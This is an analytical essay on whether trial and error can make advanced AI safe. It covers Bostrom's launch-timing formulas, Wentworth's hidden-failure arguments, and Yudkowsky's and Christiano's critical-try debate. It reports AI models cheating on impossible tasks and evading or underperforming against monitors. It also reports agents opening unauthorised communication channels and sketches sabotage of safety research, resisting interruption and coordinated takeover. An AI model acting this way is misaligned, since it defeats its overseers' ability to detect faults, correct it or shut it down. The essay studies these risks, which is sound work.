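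Going faster lowers state risk. If existing systems carry a 1% risk of catastrophe each month and the next generation would remove it, waiting two years for that generation means a 21% risk. Shortening the wait to one year reduces the risk to 11%. Stopping development does not remove this kind of danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a pause in which systems that have outrun safety research remain dangerous until the research catches up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about technology in general: a world that stagnated forever at any fixed level of danger would eventually suffer a catastrophe.

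Speed doesn't change total step risk if each step is equally dangerous whenever it happens. Twelve attempts at 1% carry an 11% risk whether they take one year or ten. But going faster raises the total if haste makes each step more dangerous. For example, a company might train two new systems a month instead of one, leaving its staff less time to investigate each. If that doubles the risk per system to 2%, the same twelve attempts carry a 22% risk. In a later version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner state more generally that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation.

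Speed can also raise state risk when safety depends on work that takes a fixed amount of time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor. The safety factor shrinks with time t as 1/(1 + t)², however fast the technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

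They present this as a limit on their main conclusion, which favours speed. In a revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high, partly because richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. But their basic argument for speed assumes that every technology affecting the danger accelerates together. A race in AI is likely to accelerate capabilities most, so it may be closer to their counterexample than to their main case.

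Whether delay helps therefore depends largely on what people do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a year's pause spent on productive safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, whereas slowing development increases the risk if the research achieves nothing. The 75% is an assumption taken from a forecasting group, so the useful result is that delay can either lower or raise the risk.

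### The human cost of delay

Bostrom argues that delay also leads to deaths, even if it makes AI safer. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might prevent most of those deaths. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette.

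His simplest calculation considers only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the promised lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

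The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay, in years, is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. Some of his results are:

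| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Even with these delays, the launch comes while the risk is still large. Rearranging the formula gives the risk that remains at the best launch date, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, launching on that date carries a 19% chance of extinction. At 50% a year, the chance is about 3%. Faster safety research therefore makes the launch much safer, and it also shortens the wait when the starting risk is high.

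The recommendation to launch now is sensitive to some assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and life after the launch is no better than life today, a 50% risk that research cannot reduce changes the advice from "launch now" to "never".

Bostrom also suggests that safety research may advance fastest just after a system capable of superhuman work exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that capability, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment. This assumes that the system can be held safely while people study it, and that a developer can wait without being overtaken. Bostrom observes that any developer's current lead is only a few months. He lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire, such as driving the work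 into secret programmes or letting computing power accumulate for a sudden jump later. He does not offer the analysis as a policy recommendation.

The main reply is that the calculation leaves out future generations, who make up most of what extinction would destroy. They could still exist after a delay, but not after a final failure. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticises this omission and adds that Bostrom largely ignores what living people want. Many people would refuse a gamble on a thousand-year life if it carried a substantial chance of killing everyone, and many care about what happens after their own deaths. Haggstrom thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody takes such a risk.

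Readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made the same point. One argued that earlier generations, reasoning this way, would have risked humanity's survival for a very slim chance of immortality. Another doubted that most people care so strongly about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked plainly, did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom answered that he regards the interests of existing people as only one part of morality, which is worth working out separately. In earlier work, he found that once future people count, even very long delays could be justified if they make extinction less likely.

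## Failures that stay hidden and corrections that do not last

Counting clean attempts works only if people can tell which attempts were clean. A developer could survive a hundred failures and learn little if its staff overlooked some, misread the causes of others, and made repairs that stopped working on the next model. These failures need not be catastrophic, so the developer could end up with a good safety record and a wrong idea of how its systems behave.

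In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that people will probably survive if they can see AI's problems and keep working on them, so anyone who wants to reduce the danger should study how this loop of finding and fixing problems breaks. Two ways were already well known. Capabilities might jump so suddenly that the first system after the jump has to be right, or a system might behave well in order to deceive its makers. Wentworth focuses on breakdowns that require neither a sudden jump nor deception.

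### Training a fault out of sight

In Wentworth's first example, a software executive pays programmers when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard and docks their pay when more appear. The programmers fix some errors, but they also stop their programs from reporting errors, so the software fails silently and the executive no longer sees what needs repair.

Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same effect. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kinds they like. This makes the faults people notice rarer, but it also favours answers whose faults they overlook. This can happen in a weak model that isn't trying to deceive anyone. He expects that a company building very capable AI will see some problems in advance, train until it no longer sees them, and take that as success.

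Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of error, of which reviewers can see 80, and training gets rid of 76 of those. Some of the 76 may really be gone, while others survive in a form that reviewers miss:

| | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After training, if all 76 are gone | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| After training, if a quarter of the 76 become hidden | 4 | 39 | 43 |

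Reviewers see a 95% improvement in both cases. The real improvement is 76% in one and 57% in the other.

The same figures support an objection to Wentworth, which is that dividing loops into those that "work" and those that "fail" is a false dichotomy. Training made the model better in both cases. If people survive whenever AI is reliable enough, a method that fixes some faults and hides others may still make it so, depending on how reliable it has to be.

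A defender of Wentworth can answer that companies repair visible faults anyway, because customers complain about them, so the outcome depends on the faults that ordinary repair misses. This is a good reason for researchers to work on hidden faults, but it doesn't show that repair achieves too little. The seriousness of the hidden faults matters more. Cutting the total from 100 to 43 is real progress if the hidden faults resemble the visible ones, but the total is the wrong measure if one of the 39 is a tendency to resist correction.

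Wentworth considers a different objection, that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity is still here. He replies that people with twentieth-century technology would have found it hard to wipe themselves out. Also, a badly run company usually goes bankrupt before its hidden problems can hurt everyone else. This protects society only while the company's failures are small by comparison.

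### Not knowing what to look for

People can also miss a fault that nobody has concealed. Wentworth imagines someone asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The design works, and the person publishes the plans. Nobody thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, so the AI had no reason to mention it, and testing the generator as a power source would not have revealed the danger.

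His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. The harm to people's brains appeared only after decades of widespread use, and a laboratory test would have had to last as long to detect it.

Asking an AI what to look for helps only if people can check the answer. Wentworth compares people in this position to a medieval lord watching someone make gunpowder for the first time. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the process is a ceremony that lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge who is right, and testing their claims would mean following a procedure that he doesn't understand and that might kill him. He would also have trouble choosing a better adviser, since people who know little about a subject struggle to recognise who knows more.

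AI reviewers already show a mild version of this problem. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, finds that they are much more likely to miss cheating unless their instructions tell them to look for it and what kind to expect. It attributes this partly to gullible reviewers and partly to other AIs that exaggerate their achievements. People can improve the instructions once they know about a kind of cheating, but that does little to help reviewers catch a new kind the first time it appears.

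Developers may soon depend much more on such reviewers. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow. AI systems would then have to check other AI systems.

### Getting what is measured

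Wentworth considers another problem, taken from an earlier essay by Christiano, more fundamental: trial and error favors goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but there is no similar way to measure success at helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote. Similarly, a police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and may lower the reported figure by discouraging complaints.

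Trial and error improves whatever people measure. At first they can notice when the measure diverges from the real goal, and choose a better one. Christiano worries that the system will eventually become too complex for people to understand well enough to do this, so they will judge their corrections by easily measured results too. People would then be unable to identify a single point at which things went wrong.

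Developments since 2022 have weakened part of this argument. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, says they therefore understand human values "fairly innately", so developers don't have to build a definition of a good life from scores alone. But a model can understand what people want and still pursue something else, particularly if its later training rewards high scores on tasks.

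### How a small error in values can pass a test

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap mathematically. In its model, researchers train a powerful agent and check that its values are close enough to human values before they deploy it. A function f scores every possible state of the world from 0 to 1 according to human values, and the agent has its own function, g. The agent passes the check if f and g differ on at most a share β of the states. After deployment, it steers the world towards the states that g scores highest.

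They call g catastrophic if the expected human score falls to its lowest possible value as the agent's optimising power grows without limit. The definition is demanding because this has to happen wherever the world starts and whichever method of optimisation the agent follows.

Their simplest example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching:

| Outcome | Human score | Agent's score |
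|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about one outcome in four, so it passes any test with β of 25% or more. How often it causes a crash depends on its power. In one of the kinds of optimiser that Cross and colleagues describe, the probability of each outcome is proportional to:

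starting probability × e^(k × agent's score)

Here k is the agent's optimising power. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50. With the human scores, the chance would fall to 14% at k = 1 and to about 0.01% at k = 10.

A stricter test may still let a catastrophic agent pass. If people consider no state perfect, the agent can pass any test that allows even one disagreement. Twenty switches have more than a million possible states, so even a tolerance of one in a million would allow one disagreement. The agent is easier to exclude if people consider many states perfect, because it must then disagree with them about all of those states as well as the worst one. If they consider 99 of 1,000 states perfect, the agent must be wrong about 100, so any tolerance below 10% excludes it.

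When states vary continuously, no tolerance above zero is strict enough. The proof adds a spike of high value to the human function at the state that people like least. However strict the test, a thin enough spike will pass because it affects so few of the sampled states, but a sufficiently powerful agent will still move towards it.

These theorems show that catastrophic agents could pass, but they don't show how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues describe their spike as unnatural and expect most natural value functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To calculate the likelihood of a catastrophic agent, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each value function. Neural networks seem to favour simple functions, which might make a spike in exactly the wrong place very rare. But the probability of a given function depends heavily on the formal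 language used to measure simplicity, so this tendency doesn't establish that such spikes are rare.

A more ordinary mistake is to give an agent all the right goals but the wrong weights. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, and ends up serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction. How much people lose depends on the available options. Suppose people value two things, a and b, at 2a + b, while the agent values them at a + 2b. If a and b have to add up to 1, the agent's choice gives people half of the value they could have had. If instead a² + b² = 1, they get 80%. This kind of error causes complete catastrophe only when the set of options is unusual.

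In the model, an agent is tested once and then deployed, with no chance to correct it afterwards, so the model describes a critical try better than a series of survivable ones. It is still relevant to trial and error because it shows how a fault could remain harmless in weak systems and become decisive in a strong one. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting how hard an agent optimises. A quantilizer, for example, chooses from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

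### Models that recognise tests and reveal less of their reasoning

A test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving said that newer models are more aware of evaluations, and that this awareness is increasing fairly rapidly. Awareness is harmless if a model behaves the same way regardless. But suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves in 10% of all other cases. If it recognises one test in ten, it will fail 9% of tests. If a later version recognises nine in ten, it will fail 1%. The developer would record a large improvement even though the model's behaviour in ordinary use had not changed.

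In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer raised a related doubt about the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. He strongly doubted that the model was secretly dangerous, but little of that confidence came from the report. He thought a company would have published much the same report if it had wrongly convinced itself that a deceptive model was safe. Test results are evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would probably have produced different results.

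Developers can check more than a model's behavior by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, but this is becoming harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write incriminating information there. In adversarial tests, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

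These tests measured the model's ability to evade monitoring more than its inclination to, since OpenAI largely relied on cases in which it had told the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside unrelated text. It also judged Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

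The two findings are hard to interpret together. If a monitor had caught 90% of Sol's misconduct but only 45% of Astra's, the number of flags would have halved even if Astra behaved no better than Sol. Nothing OpenAI reported suggests that detection fell that much, and its other alignment tests also favoured Astra. But to compare two models by the number of faults it finds, a developer has to know whether it is equally good at finding them in both.

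Accounts of the cause differ. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a reported design in which part of the model's reasoning is not in ordinary language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised the original report for causing undue alarm. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) gives OpenAI's explanation that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which the company says it did not intend. An outside commentary, *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, concludes that Astra can still be monitored, but substantially less well than Sol, and that greater capability alone probably does not explain the difference.

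If the change was unintended, it was an unusual failure because it harmed nobody directly but made later failures harder to find. Developers usually ask whether a repair will carry over to the next model, but they also have to ask whether their detection methods will still work on it.

### Repairs that leave the cause in place

OpenAI had a warning before the Hugging Face break-in. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, an essay that draws on the outside investigation by METR, recounts that in June 2026 some of the company's agents found an unauthorized way to communicate. OpenAI noticed unusual traffic and shut the channel down without working out what had happened. This removed only a symptom, as did the airline's changes to its Comets when it didn't know why the first had crashed. In July the agents found a better channel.

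Retraining a model can go wrong in a similar way. In November 2026 Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto on the risk of an AI takeover. The broadcaster Rob Wiblin, introducing the published text, summarises Christiano as saying that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A developer that sees cheating disappear from its records can't tell from the records alone whether the model has stopped cheating or is cheating more cleverly.

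A simple calculation shows why the outcome is mixed. Suppose a task is impossible. An honest model scores 0, a model that cheats without detection scores 1, and one that gets caught loses 4 points. If d is the chance of detection, the average reward for cheating is:

(1 − d) − 4d = 1 − 5d

Training discourages a clumsy trick that reviewers catch 80% of the time, because it scores −3 on average, but encourages a subtle one that they catch 10% of the time, because it averages +0.5. Raising the penalty to 9 would reduce the subtle trick's average to zero, but a trick with a 5% chance of detection would still average above zero. Rewarding honesty is more reliable. If a model scored 1 for correctly reporting that the task was impossible, no trick with any chance of detection would score higher on average.

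Astral Codex Ten makes the same argument in words. Developers reward models for success, including on tasks that turn out to be impossible, and penalise them for getting caught cheating, which teaches them not to get caught. The essay criticises the economics blogger Nicholas Decker for comparing alignment to aviation safety: engineers fix one small problem after another without a grand theory of why aircraft crash. In the essay's analogy, slow-witted demons have enslaved Decker. They beat him for each mistake and each attempt to escape until he stops trying. Then they decide to make a million copies of him, stronger than themselves, and to deal with any new problems as they arise. They could predict very little about what the copies will do from his obedience so far.

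The analogy assumes that an AI resembles a person who wants to be free, and nobody knows how far that is true. The agents in the Hugging Face case had gone through ordinary alignment training and cheated anyway, but unlike Decker, they took few steps to hide their actions from people, whom they hardly seemed to consider. The essay also concedes that research so far finds that bad behaviour learned from this kind of training doesn't immediately spread to very different situations. And OpenAI can remove impossible tasks from its tests, which addresses a cause instead of a symptom. The essay's greater concern is that training as a whole, even when done competently, pushes models towards goals nobody intended.

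### Will deception be clumsy at first?

The alignment researcher Sam Marks offers a reason for optimism, which is that models' first attempts at deception should be clumsy enough for people to catch. If models gradually get better at deceiving, some will try it before they are good at it. Developers would then get warnings and could study the problem while failures are still survivable.

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits this expectation. A year after it described models that resorted to blackmail, Anthropic reported four new kinds of failure in simulations: models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later results, and coached people to disclose confidential information. Anthropic regards these as early warning signs and stresses that they were not real incidents. Redwood Research's essay says that its author had not seen Anthropic's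 models, at least, tell direct and obviously intentional lies, but that their reports on very hard tasks were often extremely misleading.

Whether a clumsy stage occurs depends on the fault. At the railway junction, an observer would see too many crashes even at low power and could investigate. Suppose instead that there are a million possible states, and that people and the agent both score all but one of them 0.5. People score the remaining state 0, and the agent scores it 1. By the same formula, the chance of ending up in that bad state is about 1 in 7,000 at k = 10, 2% at k = 20, and 77% at k = 30. A developer that tested the agent a few hundred times at k = 10 would probably see nothing wrong. The example shows that a fault's effects can appear suddenly as power increases, even if the fault itself stays the same. It can't show how quickly real systems would change, because the units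 of power are arbitrary.

A clumsy stage also helps only if developers use it well. Penalising each clumsy deception may select for skilful deception, whereas treating it as evidence of what the training rewards lets developers change the training. Anthropic has based much of its safety research on an approach called Bumpers, which relies on repeated correction. It hypothesises, though it says it is not certain, that developers who keep correcting a model are fairly likely to stop seeing warning signs after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that the resulting model is then very likely to be aligned. Wentworth would also expect the warning signs to stop if the model's problems had become invisible.

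The disagreement is largely about how many independent ways developers have to detect a warning sign. Three independent checks that each miss 20% of serious faults would all miss the same fault less than 1% of the time. But if all three rely on the chain of thought, a model that stops writing down its intentions could get past all of them. Checks work best when training has not pushed the model to pass them.

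Reading a model's internal states might provide such a check. A model that gives a false answer may still represent the true one somewhere in its network, and a researcher who could find it would not have to rely on what the model writes. Researchers can test such a method on model organisms, whose faults they already know. In related work, Anthropic has developed introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning, the later and narrower part of its training. The technique also worked on models whose fine-tuning had been very different. OpenAI concluded from Astra's results that it needs ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

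Another approach is to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic versions of this had worked better than he expected, although he thinks many methods will start to fail once models are far beyond human ability. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is optimistic about it, partly because current models are more aligned than he had anticipated. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

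If developers train a model until readings of its internal states look good, they could select for faults that the readings miss, as with other tests. Keeping the readings out of training would avoid this, but it would not address Karnofsky's worry that a model may change once it has the chance to take control. A more capable model may also represent its goals differently, in which case developers would have to retest a reading method that worked on its predecessor.

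## The first attempt whose failure cannot be corrected

Developers can recheck their methods on each new model only as long as they survive the models on which those methods fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that rechecking stops protecting them when it matters most. He made the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and returned to it in a May 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

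### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument has five premises:

1. If developers keep building more capable AI, they will eventually build a system that could kill or disempower everyone if it tried.
2. If it tries and succeeds, nobody gets another attempt.
3. Everything people know beforehand about controlling that system must therefore come from experiments on AI that could not have killed them.
4. The dangerous system will differ from the earlier ones in ways that affect whether the safety methods work.
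5. When people barely understand how something works, their first methods usually fail under conditions they have not tested.

He concludes that the methods developers use on the first such system will probably fail, and that the developers will have no chance to correct them.

The first two premises describe a critical try, and the third follows from them. People might survive a system capable of killing them because it never attempts to, but the first critical try would already be over, and anything they learned from it would come too late to help with it. Most of the dispute is therefore about the fourth and fifth premises.

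Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem by trial and error if they had enough tries. In the passage of *AGI Ruin* that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky imagines that people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed everything. He expects that they would find out which ideas work within a hundred years.

Yudkowsky's main reason for the fourth premise is that an AI's opportunities change along with its abilities. A system that cannot take over, and reasons correctly, will conclude that it cannot, so it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. The borrower may repay the ten dollars because stealing it isn't worth the trouble. An AI is also much more intelligent by the time it can take over than it was when it was tested.

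### Viking 1 and two other failures

Yudkowsky's first historical example is Viking 1, a NASA lander that had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Nobody could go and repair it, but the engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio in case of unexpected problems. In November 1982 they sent an update to make the battery run until its voltage fell to a set minimum, instead of for a fixed time after each charge.

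The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions from Earth, including any that would have restored the lost software. Engineers estimated where the antenna might be pointing and tried to regain contact, but never succeeded.

Engineers could correct many kinds of fault over the radio link, but not a fault in the link itself. An update that could damage the link was therefore a critical try, even though the engineers only meant to change a battery setting. AI developers similarly depend on being able to monitor, retrain and shut down a model. Suppose they train a model to finish more of its tasks, and the training also makes it resist interruption. They can repair this fault while they control the computers the model runs on, but it could be permanent if the model is capable enough to take that control away.

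Engineers can protect a repair mechanism, for example by storing the antenna software where no update can overwrite it. Yudkowsky accepts that such measures help but thinks they do not remove the underlying problem. He compares them to wings, which keep an aircraft in the air without making it weightless.

The other two cases illustrate different parts of the argument:

- **Mars Observer.** NASA lost contact with this $813 million probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics, but tests on Earth could not reproduce 11 months of leakage without gravity.
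- **The Maginot Line.** France began building these border fortifications in 1929, using the lessons of the First World War. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest, expecting that an army would need at least three days to get through and that French troops could arrive in time. In May 1940 the German army crossed faster than that, and France fell. French soldiers could lose many small fights and recover, but the country could not lose the war and start again.

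Yudkowsky chose these cases because they ended in failure, so they cannot show how often first attempts fail. Viking 1 also reached Mars and worked for years without anyone touching it, which supports a more hopeful view. Germany had only one chance to carry out its invasion plan in 1940, and the plan worked. Having only one attempt makes failure more serious, but the chance of failure depends on how hard the task is and how well people understand it.

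Yudkowsky bases his pessimism on that lack of understanding. He acknowledges that most space probes built by careful engineers succeed, but NASA knew far more about the conditions in space than AI researchers know about the inside of their models. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to build a contagious virus that stops people ageing. The engineer would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of how such a virus would work, and careful procedures cannot make up for that. Yudkowsky thinks a competent engineer would refuse to build superintelligence with today's methods for the same reason.

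He accepts that people can learn beforehand. In 2022 he wrote that they could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, and he thinks earlier missions helped Mars Observer get as far as it did. He does not claim that an AI takeover would be instantaneous, or that every mistake with a superintelligence would be fatal. He also rejects the idea, which critics often attribute to him, that researchers should get everything right from pure theory. He says mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle.

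### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano agreed in 2022 that developers have to succeed on the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he complained that Yudkowsky often slides from this claim to a much stronger one, that experiments and failures before the critical try teach nothing about alignment. The 2026 essay disowns the stronger claim. Christiano's complaint still had some basis, because *AGI Ruin* was very negative about how useful the earlier lessons would be. One reader who compared the two texts called Christiano's paraphrase a mild exaggeration.

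Christiano expects people to learn a lot from ordinary research. Researchers can already study small-scale examples of alignment failures. They also have open theoretical questions and standards for understanding neural networks that they cannot yet meet, so they can measure progress before a dangerous system exists.

He also doubts that developers will have to make one drastic jump from weak systems to strong ones, because they can keep training a system to behave well as its intelligence gradually increases. He compares this to breeding animals. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would probably stay that way across the present range of human ability. But he adds that the process might plausibly break down far beyond that range, so his own comparison doesn't settle whether it would work for superintelligence.

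Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that conceals its abilities until it can win. Christiano answers that developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, so training would select against a system that held back and scored worse. He therefore expects people to see AIs that can do something slightly less impressive before any AI can design an extremely dangerous technology. This argument is stronger for abilities than for motives, because a system can show everything it is able to do, and score well, while hiding what it would do with power.

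Christiano thinks researchers can also study such deception in advance. Solving it would let them study the other problems, which they might otherwise never see. He also expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. By the time AI can double the overall pace of AI research, it should be able to greatly speed up work on safety.

Christiano concludes that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. People usually fix a technology because its failures force them to, but a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so customers and profits may not force it to solve the problem until it is too late. If he is right, researchers could do the necessary experiments in time, but companies might not wait for the results.

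### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith questions whether a critical try has to happen at all. He also points out that people sometimes succeed at complex technical tasks the first time, as they did with the moon landing. They usually do this by first working in safer settings that are similar enough to the dangerous one. Whether such settings exist for AI is a separate question from whether people get only one attempt.

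His answer to whether a critical try has to happen depends on how AIs might gain a decisive strategic advantage. He distinguishes four kinds:

| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower people | What failure requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI, without help from others | That AI tries to take over |
| Coordination | Several AIs that are able to work together | All of them try, and they coordinate |
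| Short-term correlation | Several AIs acting separately within a short period | All of them seek power within that period |
| Long-term correlation | Several AIs acting separately over a long period | All of them seek power during that longer period |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any AI from gaining a unilateral advantage. They would need to keep power widely distributed and improve their defences as quickly as AI improves. This would be much harder if one system could rapidly copy or improve itself. He counts copies of a model as one AI if they have the same origin and are working towards the same outcome, so a unilateral takeover could involve a million copies.

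Preventing a unilateral advantage may create the conditions for a coordination advantage. For example, people might need superintelligent AI to defend their networks against a superintelligent hacker, more AI to supervise assistants whose work they can't follow, and still more to resist an army that uses AI. No single system could then take over, but the defensive systems and the systems they guard against might be able to do so together.

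People could reduce this danger by relying more on human guards, conventional tools and AI that does not act as an agent. They could also deny AI systems private ways to communicate. Carlsmith expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent systems, and OpenAI's agents have already found unauthorised channels twice, in June and July 2026.

AIs that cannot communicate with each other could still try to seize power at about the same time. A war or natural disaster could improve many AIs' chances of success at once. One AI's attempt could also prompt others to act, either because it weakens people's defences or because the others expect to share in the result. None of them would need to plan in advance. Such a failure is less likely if they would all have to act within a shorter period.

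A long-term correlation advantage gives people more time to respond. Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto computers in one country, and an unrelated AI does the same elsewhere six months later. If people regain full control after the first escape, they can face the second with their defences intact. People lose control only if escapes accumulate faster than they can be corrected. Carlsmith therefore considers a long-term correlation advantage easier to avoid than a short-term one.

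For trial and error, the main difference between the four kinds is how much warning they are likely to give. A single AI with a hidden fault could cause a failure that cannot be corrected in one attempt. With long-term correlation, people would survive the first few escapes and could learn from them if they noticed. A developer who prepares only for one rogue system might also miss the other three kinds, because models that each pass their own safety test could still take over together.

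### Does the cost of a new model prevent a takeover?

Transformer reports Adrià Garriga-Alonso's argument for repeated attempts, which rules out a decisive strategic advantage partly because each new model is expensive. He does not explain the connection, but his reasoning is probably that an AI trying to leap ahead of everyone else would need a far more powerful successor. Training one takes a huge number of computers, which the AI could not easily obtain unnoticed. He also cites slow, smooth progress, which would give developers time to compare a new system with the last one.

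The rest of his plan, described in *Alignment will happen by default* (2025), is for developers to use an aligned model to supervise the training of a slightly better one, which would then supervise the next. He thinks this will work because models learn from human writing what people consider good and bad, so further training easily steers them towards good behaviour.

His evidence comes from current systems. He cites an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave built a lie detector that reads a model's internal states, then rewarded the model for passing it. The model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. He also notes that researchers can read models' written reasoning and, by his account, have never seen a model scheme to take over the world. He uses this to address the objection that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. If they were waiting until they could,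 he would expect to see some sign of it in their reasoning.

Readers of the essay disputed how honest current models are. One cited Anthropic's own finding that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time even when told to report the problem. Another showed ChatGPT inventing quotations from a document it could not read. Garriga-Alonso considered the invented quotations a reliability problem but called them "a bit of an update" against his view. These examples suggest that training has not made models reliably honest, though they don't show that models seek power.

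The capital argument applies best to a sudden takeover by one new model, and less well to many copies of a model that companies have already paid for. Copying a model costs far less than training it, so a single training run can produce a very large number of systems with the same hidden fault. High training costs may also leave the world dependent on a few companies' models, which would make many systems more likely to fail together.

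A misaligned model might also do lasting damage without being able to take over. Developers increasingly use their models to help design the next ones. A misaligned model given this work could sabotage safety research, perhaps by reversing the result of an experiment, and train its successor to share its goals. The company would then fund that successor. The decisive mistake would be trusting the earlier model with the research, even though people could still have shut it down at the time.

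Garriga-Alonso answers that the previous model, lie detectors and written reasoning would all help expose sabotage. Independent checks would make sabotage harder, since a model would have to falsify its results consistently enough to fool all of them. But reversing a result may take very little reasoning, so the written reasoning might not reveal it. GPT-6 Astra already writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessor, which makes this check weaker.

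### How far lessons carry over

People in this debate disagree about how much experiments on weaker systems reduce the risk of the first critical try. Almost nobody thinks the experiments are worthless or that they guarantee success. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay called the disagreement quantitative and said the essay did little to settle it.

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to measure. Suppose a safety method has a 10% chance of containing a fault that tests on weaker systems could reveal. It also has a 20% chance of failing because of some change that occurs only in the dangerous system. If the two are independent, the total risk of failure is:

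1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%

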